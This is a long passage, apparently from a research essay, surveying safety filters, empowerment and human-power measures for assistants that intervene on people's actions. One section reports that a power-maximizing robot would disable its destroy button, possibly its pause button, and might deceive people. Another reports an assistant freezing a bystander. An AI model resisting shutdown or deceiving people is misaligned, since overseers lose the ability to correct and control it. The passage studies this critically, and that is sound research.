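The tests with simulated pilots could not have revealed this problem, because those pilots follow fixed rules and a copilot cannot discourage them. The learner in Wagener and colleagues' design adapts by giving up whatever triggers an override. That is the intended result for a robot in training, but for the walker it would be the loss that the reward should prevent.

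A better test would compare what people do when they have the observer with what they did before. If a walker used to go out 50 days a year and now goes out 10, the reward function should penalize the observer for the missing 40 days unless something else explains the drop, such as a bad knee or an accurate warning about the risk that changed the walker's mind.

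## Can safety be enforced while changing the actor's actions as little as possible?

An observer that is penalized for each intervention will accept some harm when the penalty for preventing it is too high. Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and robots often require instead that the observer keep the actor out of danger, and only then that it interfere as little as possible. They call this observer a *safety filter*. It passes the actor's action through unchanged unless the action would put future safety at risk.

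*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) sets out the theory for robots that choose their own actions. The theory also applies when a person is at the controls.

### From the failure set to the last-resort rule

The designer first lists the states that must never occur, which form the *failure set*. For a car heading towards a wall, these are the states in which the car has hit the wall.

To be safe, a system must be able to remain outside the failure set, not just be outside it now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

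The filter therefore needs a number that looks ahead. Let $g(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values inside the failure set. The *safety value* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car takes the safest possible actions from now on:

$$V(x) = \min\big\{g(x),\; \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows action $u$. Suppose the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 25 meters to stop. If the wall is 35 meters away, the safety value is 10, because the car can still stop with 10 meters to spare. If the wall is 20 meters away, the value is −5 and a crash is inevitable.

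The states with a value of at least zero make up the *largest safe set*, which is every state where the car can still avoid failure. On the grid, the failure set is the pit at Y3. An actor on any other square can still avoid it, so the largest safe set is the other eleven squares.

Smaller safe sets are easier to find but less useful. A robot that never moves will never hit anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may not want it. An observer that holds the actor at W1 uses a safe set of one square.

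The *last-resort rule* uses the whole of the largest safe set:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{actor}} & \text{if } V(f(x,u_{\text{actor}})) \ge 0\\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the fallback is the action with the highest safety value. On the grid, this is the late rule, which refuses only the step into Y3. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter overrides only actions that would leave the largest safe set. The designer can build it without knowing what the actor wants to do.

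Designers can calculate the largest safe set exactly only for systems with up to about six continuous variables. Uncertainty also shrinks the set. If the road might be wet and the car might brake at only 4 m/s², it could need 50 meters to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that guarantees safety in the worst case would then have to act twice as far from the wall, even when the road is dry.

A worst-case guarantee would leave an email reader almost no freedom. Any link might be fraudulent, so the reader is certain to be safe only if they never open one. Hsu and colleagues also describe filters that keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit, which they consider appropriate where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited.

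### A last resort for fighter pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the developer Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots saved.

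The system keeps predicting where one fixed recovery maneuver would take the aircraft, and starts the maneuver when the predicted path comes too close to the ground, rather than calculating the largest safe set. The quality of the maneuver therefore affects the pilot's freedom. If turning would avoid a mountain but pulling up would not, a filter that can only pull up has to act earlier than one that can also turn. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filter designs of this general kind by the states in which each leaves the actor alone.

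Hobbs and colleagues report that the system had to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance. The system must not take over during landings or aerial refueling, and pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

The designers also measured what counts as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery at the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance.

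A last-moment takeover takes away almost none of an unconscious pilot's freedom, but it takes away more when the actor is awake and has chosen to operate near the limit, as racing drivers do.

### Choosing the closest safe action

The last-resort rule ignores the actor's input once it takes over, so its corrections can be large and sudden. If the actor keeps pushing towards the boundary, control may also switch rapidly back and forth between the actor and the filter.

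The *barrier method* starts earlier and looks for the safe action closest to the actor's own:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{actor}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V(x).$$

The rate $\alpha$ limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. With a margin of 10 and a rate of 0.2, the margin may fall by at most 2 in one step. If it falls by the full 2, it may then fall by at most 1.6, then by 1.28, and so on, so it never reaches zero.

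The car is 35 meters from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the filter acts every tenth of a second. If the driver coasts, the margin falls from 10 to 8 in the first step, which is allowed. Coasting for another step would reduce it to 6, below that step's limit of 6.4, so the filter brakes at about 1.6 m/s², a fifth of full braking. If the driver is already braking at 1 m/s², the filter adds only about 0.6 m/s².

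A last-resort filter would wait half a second while the driver coasts, then brake as hard as possible. A driver who was about to brake anyway would have time to do so, whereas the barrier filter would already have intervened. The barrier filter makes gentler corrections, but it also corrects drivers who would not have needed any.

In the barrier method, the observer maximizes the actor's freedom subject to a safety constraint, where freedom is measured by how little the observer changes the actor's input. The constraint applies at every step, so the observer can't meet it by choosing randomly between a safe policy and a risky one, as it could with a limit on average harm.

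The observer also minimizes its correction one step at a time. A small correction now may lead to a large one later, for instance if the observer lets a driver approach a bend on a path that will require hard braking. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg et al., 2023) addresses this weakness with a version of the method that accounts for future trajectories.

The principle of minimal intervention predates the studies below. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes an observer that simulates thousands of possible inputs at every moment. It discards those that lead to an unsafe state within a set time, then applies the remaining input closest to the person's.

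Twenty people used this approach to control a simulated balancing robot and a simulated race car. Their only task was to avoid unsafe areas, so the observer had no goal to infer. Safety improved, while satisfaction stayed high and frustration low. However, the approach can miss a danger beyond its time limit. At 30 m/s, looking one second ahead covers 30 meters of road, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 meters to stop.

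### A test with 83 drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of filter in a realistic racing simulator. Participants drove a powerful car around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals, and could try to overtake a slower car. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as failure.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups with similar driving experience. Twenty-nine drove with a barrier filter, 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Each person drove three sessions:

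1. five minutes without assistance;
2. ten minutes with the filter assigned to their group, or with none;
3. five minutes without assistance.

Before the second session, the researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect all groups alike. Both filters used the same learned safety value and displayed arrows showing how they changed the driver's input.

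The study had four main measures:

- **Safety:** how often drivers left the track or hit the other car, and how confident they felt about driving safely.
- **Agency:** the size of the change to the driver's input, and how much in control drivers felt.
- **Comfort:** how abruptly the car's acceleration and the final inputs changed, and how smooth the drive felt.
- **Satisfaction:** how happy drivers were with the session.

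The researchers calculated the change to the driver's input as

$$\lVert u_{\text{driver}} - u_{\text{applied}} \rVert_2,$$

where $u$ contains the steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Moving the steering from the center to one extreme, with no other change, counts as 1.

The table shows how the barrier filter did in the second session. "Similar" means that the study found no statistically significant difference.

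| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | Similar |
| Collisions | Similar | Similar |
| All failures | Fewer | Similar |
| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | Similar |
| Feeling of control | Similar | Stronger |
| Feeling of smoothness | Similar | Stronger |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

The barrier filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of driving time against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). In the last-resort group, drivers' feeling of control fell between the first and second sessions.

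These results strongly favor the barrier filter over the last-resort filter for this kind of driving. Drivers with the barrier filter felt better about the experience, and there was no sign that they were less safe.

### How often, or how much?

The barrier filter spent about 54% more time intervening than the other filter, but its average change to the input was about 40% smaller. A fixed penalty for each overridden time step, like the one Tan and colleagues used, would therefore have favored the other filter, which made drivers feel less in control.

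The drivers' answers were consistent with the size of the changes, but the study can't show that size alone explains them. The last-resort filter was also more abrupt and didn't take into account what the driver was doing. Any of these differences could have made drivers feel less in control.

Changing the actor's inputs less can also make the result less smooth. Oh and colleagues tested ten settings of the barrier filter with a software driver. When they let the safety margin shrink more slowly, the drive became smoother, but the filter changed the inputs more. They chose a rate of 0.3 for the human study because it felt good in their own trials, and it was later the best compromise in the software test. That test gave equal weight to the input change and the two measures of smoothness, so a designer who cared more about freedom might choose a faster rate.

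The size of an input change is easy to measure without knowing the actor's goal. But like the penalties for severity and duration, it doesn't reflect how much an option matters to the actor. A slight steering correction may end an attempt to overtake, while a much larger cut in throttle may delay the driver only briefly.

A later experiment suggests that physical measures can mislead in another way. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people supervise a simulated car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so here the person had to correct the machine. In one mode, the driver and the machine could steer at the same time. In the other, the machine let go of the wheel when the driver applied enough force.

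Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the machine pushed harder against each other, as the researchers had predicted. But with the shared wheel, drivers felt more in control when there was more conflict, perhaps because they could push back and get their way. This second result needs to be replicated, because it came from an exploratory analysis of many relationships that didn't correct for chance findings. It is still a reason to ask people about their experience as well as measuring forces and inputs.

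People may also disagree about whether they want help at all. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to move a virtual robot arm around obstacles and put three cubes in a basket. Some conditions blended the person's commands with those of an automatic helper. Blending two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. If the person steers to the left of a pole and the helper steers to the right, the average goes straight into the pole. A barrier filter can correct the command after blending.

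Some of the ten participants preferred no help, and the others preferred the automatic helper with the barrier filter. The differences in their ratings were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Averages could hide such a split in a larger study too, so letting each actor choose the level of help may work better than looking for one setting that suits everyone.

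*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) applies a barrier to the assistance itself. It sets workload limits using a model of the operator working without help, then restricts the automation to keep the workload within them. The filter can always meet this constraint because the automation can disengage. An observer guarding a pit can't rely on this, since disengaging may let the actor fall.

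### What the racing study does not establish

Drivers with the barrier filter reported about as much control as drivers with no filter, but this is not enough to support Oh and colleagues' conclusion that the filter does not compromise agency. The group with no filter had the highest average score for control, and a comparison between groups of 29 and 25 people would more often than not miss a drop of half a standard deviation. To show that agency was practically equal, the researchers would have needed to decide beforehand how large a loss was acceptable, then show that the true loss was smaller.

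The drivers may also have come to depend on the filters. In the third session, average lap times got worse in both filter groups but improved in the unassisted group. These differences were not statistically significant either, but a longer study should check for them. A filter that leaves people less able to drive without it reduces their freedom, even if its corrections are small.

The safety constraint is also less firm in practice than in the mathematics. The filter learned its safety value by driving in the simulator for more than three weeks, and nothing guarantees that the learned value is correct everywhere. When the researchers let the filter search all possible inputs for the one closest to the driver's that seemed safe, the results were not safe enough, so they restricted the search to mixtures of the driver's input and the fallback's.

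This restriction made driving safer, but the filter no longer always finds the smallest sufficient change. If the fallback would brake and turn right, every mixture includes some of both, even when light braking alone would have been enough.

Collisions did not fall significantly. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because they did not train the filter against an opponent that was trying to cause a crash. Driving side by side with such an opponent would never be safe, so the filter would have made overtaking impossible. They gave up a guarantee against collisions so that people could race, a tradeoff that applies well beyond racing.

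Other barrier filters also fall short of their guarantees. In simulated tests by Guler and colleagues, a robot arm moving through a narrow frame had about 17 collisions per run with a barrier constraint, compared with 19 when obstacle avoidance was enforced only by a penalty. The constraint made contacts shorter and shallower, but it could not prevent them all because the filter acted in discrete steps and used approximations. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested barrier-based assistance for people steering a legged robot. The assistance reduced their effort, but the user study found no statistically significant improvement in safety.

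Even a perfect filter prevents only the outcomes that its designers define as failures. In the racing study, a driver who wanted to cut across the grass could not, because the designers had counted leaving the track as a failure. It is harder to decide which outcomes of a conversation count as failures. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes filters for conversations with AI systems that change the machine's words. For example, an assistant giving cooking advice might specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user heats the wrong one.

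For the email reader, the designer could define failure as opening a fraudulent page or as sending a password to one. Under the first definition, even a filter that makes the smallest possible correction always stops people from looking at a fake page out of curiosity, which the second definition allows.

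## Can an observer protect freedom without knowing the actor's goal?

A safety filter doesn't account for the actor's goal, so it can't distinguish a correction that ruins the actor's plans from one that makes no difference to them. An observer could try to learn the goal, or it could protect the actor's ability to reach many different goals without knowing which one the actor has.

### Learning what the actor wants

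Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learning approach as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta),$$

which depends on the state, on what each player does, and on $\theta$, a description of what the human cares about. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates it as the human acts.

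Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behavior. If a robot adopted the reward of someone who wants coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, the robot instead aims for the human to get what they want.

Sharing a reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a human makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.51, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that the human prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. The human gives up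 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

An observer built this way would not need separate terms for freedom and safety. If the actor minds being interrupted, $\theta$ includes that, and each interruption lowers the observer's reward by as much as the actor minds it. The observer would still escort an actor who is happy to be escorted.

However, the game assumes that both players see the state of the world. The actor on the grid cannot see the pit, so an observer that treats every step as evidence of what the actor wants might conclude that the actor wants to enter it. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to infer the actor's beliefs as well as its goals.

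### When the observer guesses wrong

Inference can also fail when the actor sees everything. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped on a grid by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. Some versions of the assistant inferred the goal from the person's steps. Another maximized the person's *empowerment*, or influence over the future. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

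| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Treats every square as a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

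In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made progress before the 1,000-step limit.

Inferring the goal therefore worked better when the list of candidates was short and correct, because the person reached the goal sooner. Interventional assist is more cautious because it overrides a pilot only when its own action is better for every candidate goal. But it too depends on the true goal being among the candidates.

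### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. For an actor in state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} \; I(A;\, S_T \mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state that results. The *mutual information* $I$ measures, in bits, how much someone would learn about the resulting state by finding out which actions the actor took. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random, so the result doesn't depend on what the actor plans to do. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*, the most information that a noisy line can carry. Here the actor's actions are the message, and the future state is what comes out at the other end.

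When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the actor can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. Two buttons that switch on the same lamp give 0 bits, while two that reliably switch on different lamps give 1 bit. If each of those two buttons switches on the wrong lamp a tenth of the time, they give only 0.53 bits. Unlike a simple count of options, empowerment therefore ignores duplicates and discounts unreliable options.

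Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors. Opening door A doesn't help, because the person is too big to fit through it. Door D leads to the same place as door C. The robot can help as much as possible by opening B and C, without knowing where the person is going.

Their assistant's reward is another weighted sum,

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}},$$

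where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a video game, so Du and colleagues used a substitute in a test with real people. They simulated ten random futures from the current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. They added this measure as a bonus to the copilot that Reddy and colleagues had designed for Lunar Lander. Twenty people played 50 rounds with the bonus and 50 without. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it.

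The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier for people to steer to the landing site. People also rated their control higher on average, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

The weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the pilot's options open but prevented the pilot from using any of them. The copilot avoided landing because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, while a landed one has nowhere left to go.

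### Keeping another agent's choices open

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) rewards a helper agent for the number of states that another software agent, the leader, can reach within $n$ steps, or for how evenly the leader's probability is spread over those states. The helper can learn by watching what happens, so unlike Du and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require a simulator in which to try out the leader's actions.

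In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future succeeded in both tests. But with a short look-ahead, some helpers stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader away from the apple, because the leader would have fewer choices of where to move in a dead end.

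For comparison, the researchers ran Du and colleagues' method with look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only with 3 steps, but it also blocked the corridor at that setting, so no setting passed both tests.

A third test comes closest to an intervention problem. Pursuers chased the leader around an arena, and three helpers were rewarded for how much choice the leader had at each step, with a small penalty for leaving the arena. The helpers learned to defend the leader, who was caught less often than when they were trained on the leader's own reward, which penalized them only when the leader was caught or left the arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues think the helpers learned more because the measure of choice gave them feedback at every step. Their reward included no penalty for the leader being caught, so this is some evidence that protecting choice can also produce safety.

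### Learning empowerment from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made empowerment practical for larger problems. Their method in effect trains two predictors of the future. One knows what the person has just done and the other does not. The assistant's reward is the extent to which the first predictor does better, measured as

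$$\log \frac{P(\text{future state} \mid \text{current state, person's action})}{P(\text{future state} \mid \text{current state})}.$$

The reward at a step is 2 bits if knowing the person's action raises the probability of what happens next from 25% to 100%, and zero if the same thing would have happened whatever the person did.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated person trained to imitate human play. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

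| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion in an empty pot before adding another to it, even though a second pot was nearly full. Filling the pot the person had chosen gave the person's action more effect.

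Myers and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough look-ahead, the empowerment an assistant achieves sets a minimum for the average reward the person receives. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, which is unlikely to be true of people. The guarantee also concerns an average over possible goals, so it does not protect any particular one.

They call their measure *effective* empowerment because it depends on what the person actually does, not the most they could do. This makes it much easier to calculate but less suitable as a measure of freedom. Suppose eight roads lead out of a village and a driver always takes the same one. Nobody learns anything new from seeing which road the driver took, so the driver's effective empowerment is zero, and an observer would lose nothing by closing the other seven.

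Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this link between predictability and low empowerment to train a programming assistant that writes the predictable part of a program and stops when it reaches a real decision. A language model estimates the probability of the text the programmer wrote next, and the training example ends before the probability of the whole passage falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 16 and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the first two have a combined probability of 0.72, and adding the third lowers it to 0.036. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first two and leave the third to the programmer.

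Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person compared with 333) and shorter ones. People accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1% compared with 6.2%) and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

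This is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but it has no bearing on whether such an assistant is safe. Someone who has opened a convincing fake login page from an email will predictably type a password, and an assistant that only completes predictable actions would type it for them.

### Counting goals instead of influence

A person can have influence without being able to get what they want, so *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by the goals that person could attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of this measure from explicit axioms, and the formulas below follow that version.

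A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability for that goal, $C_g(s)$, is the probability that they would attain it from state $s$ if they tried, with a small discount for delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal sure to be reached in five moves counts as 0.951 and one sure to be reached in seven counts as 0.932, so a detour slightly reduces the person's power.

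A person's individual power is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^2.$$

If the actor can reach $k$ goals with certainty and no others, this is $\log_2 k$. The logarithm makes the bits from independent choices add up. Someone with four shirts and eight pairs of trousers has 2 + 3 = 5 bits of choice, which corresponds to 32 outfits. Squaring the capabilities favors reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits, because each of the four possible outcomes has a capability of one half.

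This resembles the capability formula discussed earlier, but it gives all goals the same weight instead of relying on a designer's judgment of which states are valuable. The observer needs a model of how people with each goal would behave, including their mistakes, but it doesn't form beliefs about which goal the person has.

Those mistakes limit how many options are worth offering. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who usually picks the right item from a menu but makes more mistakes as the menu gets longer. At one level of accuracy, a menu of six items is about ideal and gives them 1.1 bits of power. With 50 items, they find the one they want only 13% of the time, and their power falls to −0.2 bits, less than with no choice.

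The next step combines the power of different people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to whoever has the least power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, their combined power is about zero. No gain to one other person with the same amount of choice, however large, can justify taking away someone's last choice between two goals. Gains to two other people could outweigh that loss, unless the designer raises $\xi$.

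The last step combines power over time and over uncertain futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right].$$

Here $\eta$ sets how strongly the observer avoids periods of low power, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it avoids the risk of them. The observer usually takes the action with the highest $L$ but sometimes takes others, because the measure may leave out something important.

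The only test so far has been small. In the 2025 work, a simulated person stood behind a locked door on a grid, and a robot that had no information about the person's goal was rewarded only for the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

### Safety without a safety term

This measure of power can handle an intervention problem without a separate penalty for harm. Suppose an actor has eight certain goals, and so 3 bits. Closing one of them leaves $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits, a loss of 0.19. Leaving it open creates a risk $p$ of a fall, after which the actor could attain only one goal. The actor would then have 0 bits, a loss of 3. If the observer simply averages bits, it should close the option when

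$$3(1-p) < 2.81, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{0.19}{3} \approx 6.4\%.$$

This is the earlier threshold of $c/H$, with $c = 0.19$ and $H = 3$, but the designer no longer sets those two numbers separately, since both come from the same count of goals. The observer prevents the fall only because an injured actor can do less.

Heitzig and Potham's full measure is more cautious. It averages $2^{-I}$, which for certain goals is 1 divided by the number of goals. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1, and counting only the moment after the decision, the observer closes the option when

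$$\frac{1-p}{8} + p > \frac{1}{7}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{49} \approx 2\%.$$

Doubling any one of the three parameters lowers the threshold to about 0.5%. The designer still decides how much freedom to trade for safety, but now does so by choosing how much weight the observer gives to the worst outcomes.

Some harms hardly affect what a person can do. A painful burn that heals in a week leaves nearly all the person's goals attainable, so this observer would do little to prevent it. A designer could add "being free of pain" as a goal, but in the example it would count no more than any other goal, and losing it would reduce the person's measured freedom by about a fifth of a bit.

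### Choices that close other choices

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing empowerment may conflict with such choices. For example, having a child limits where a couple can go on vacation, but people don't want an assistant that tries to stop them from having children.

An observer that averages bits treats having a wanted child in the same way as an unwanted fall. Suppose one of the eight goals is having a child, and people who do so can afterwards attain only two of the eight. They drop from 3 bits to 1. Closing this option leaves everyone with seven goals, a loss of about 0.193 bits each, so the observer gains by closing it whenever more than 9.6% of people would choose it ($0.193/2 \approx 0.096$). The gain grows as more people would choose to have a child.

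One reply is that commitments also create options. Parents can do many things with a child that they couldn't do before, and if the list of goals includes those things, the loss of options may disappear. This is fair, but whether the observer lets the couple have a child then depends on how thoroughly someone wrote the list.

Another reply is that an observer has no reason to veto commitments if it counts only what people can attain now, because blocking a goal always reduces what they can attain and gains nothing. However, such an observer also wouldn't prevent a fall if the person would lose options only afterwards.

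Heitzig and Potham show that an observer might instead ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. In their example, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the observer ignores the future, and there is a small discount for delay. One request for confirmation raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. A second would lower it slightly, because the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake would outweigh the errors caught. The observer eventually does what the person wants, since otherwise the person could never attain that goal.

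Confirmation works well for accidental orders, but it doesn't help when an observer that cares about the future expects a deliberate choice to reduce the person's power. The most direct solution is to give more weight to the goals people probably have. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a middle ground between their approach and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but it brings back the risk of guessing those goals wrong.

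### Which goals count?

Counting goals has the same problem as counting routes or squares, because the result depends on how finely the designer divides them, even when the danger stays the same. Suppose the dangerous option in the example is a visit to a viewpoint. If the designer lists visits at dawn, noon, dusk and night as separate goals, the actor has eleven goals, and closing the viewpoint removes four of them. The threshold for closing it rises from 6.4% to 19%. If the designer instead splits each of the other seven goals into ten, the threshold falls to 0.3%.

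Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one goal. They hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about each individual. This would probably produce a more sensible list than a designer could write by hand. But two reasonable lists could give very different thresholds, so a designer should check how much the observer's decisions change from one list to another.

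### Could the actor switch the observer off?

A powerful helper increases what people can attain, so losing it reduces their power. Heitzig and Potham analyzed a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It may also disable the pause button if it is very helpful or expects people to pause it often.

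F-16 pilots can turn off their collision-avoidance system, but an observer that maximized their power might not let them turn it off. It might also deceive people about what others are likely to do, if false beliefs would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behavior is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's total power. But on Pettit's view of freedom, an observer that people cannot remove seriously threatens their freedom, however many goals it helps them attain.

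The same measure also rewards the observer for making binding promises about its future behavior, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It could promise never to disable its off switch, but an observer following this measure would do so only if it expected the benefits to exceed what would be lost if it were destroyed.

### When helping one person limits another

An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer good ones for the manager's colleagues. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this kind of loss *bystander disempowerment*. They generated 400 small grids, each with a simulated user and bystander, and boxes that could block their way. An assistant learned to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers checked whether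 the bystander had less influence over the future than with an assistant that acted at random.

The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

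The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

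The assistant sometimes did harm by doing nothing. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant never learned to let the bystander out. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck, so a bystander can lose influence by comparison even if the trained assistant changes nothing. The percentages give the share of grids with a loss, not the size of the losses.

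The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 grids. In the 106 where helping only the user had reduced the bystander's influence, the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power would make a similar trade-off while giving extra protection to whoever had less power. Both approaches require the observer to know who is affected, which is easy on a grid with two people but much harder for a mail program whose user writes to thousands.

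### Leaving nobody worse off

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a condition in 2020 that doesn't involve adding up goals. For each goal $g$ in a chosen set $G$, let $V_g(\text{on})$ be how well people could achieve $g$ with the machine switched on, and $V_g(\text{off})$ how well they could achieve it with the machine off. The machine satisfies *non-obstruction* if

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

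On the grid, let $G$ contain eleven goals, one for reaching each safe square. The late rule, which blocks only the step into the pit, satisfies non-obstruction because it makes Z3 easier to reach and leaves the other ten squares as reachable as before. The early rule violates non-obstruction because an actor who wants to visit W3 could do so with the observer off but not with it on.

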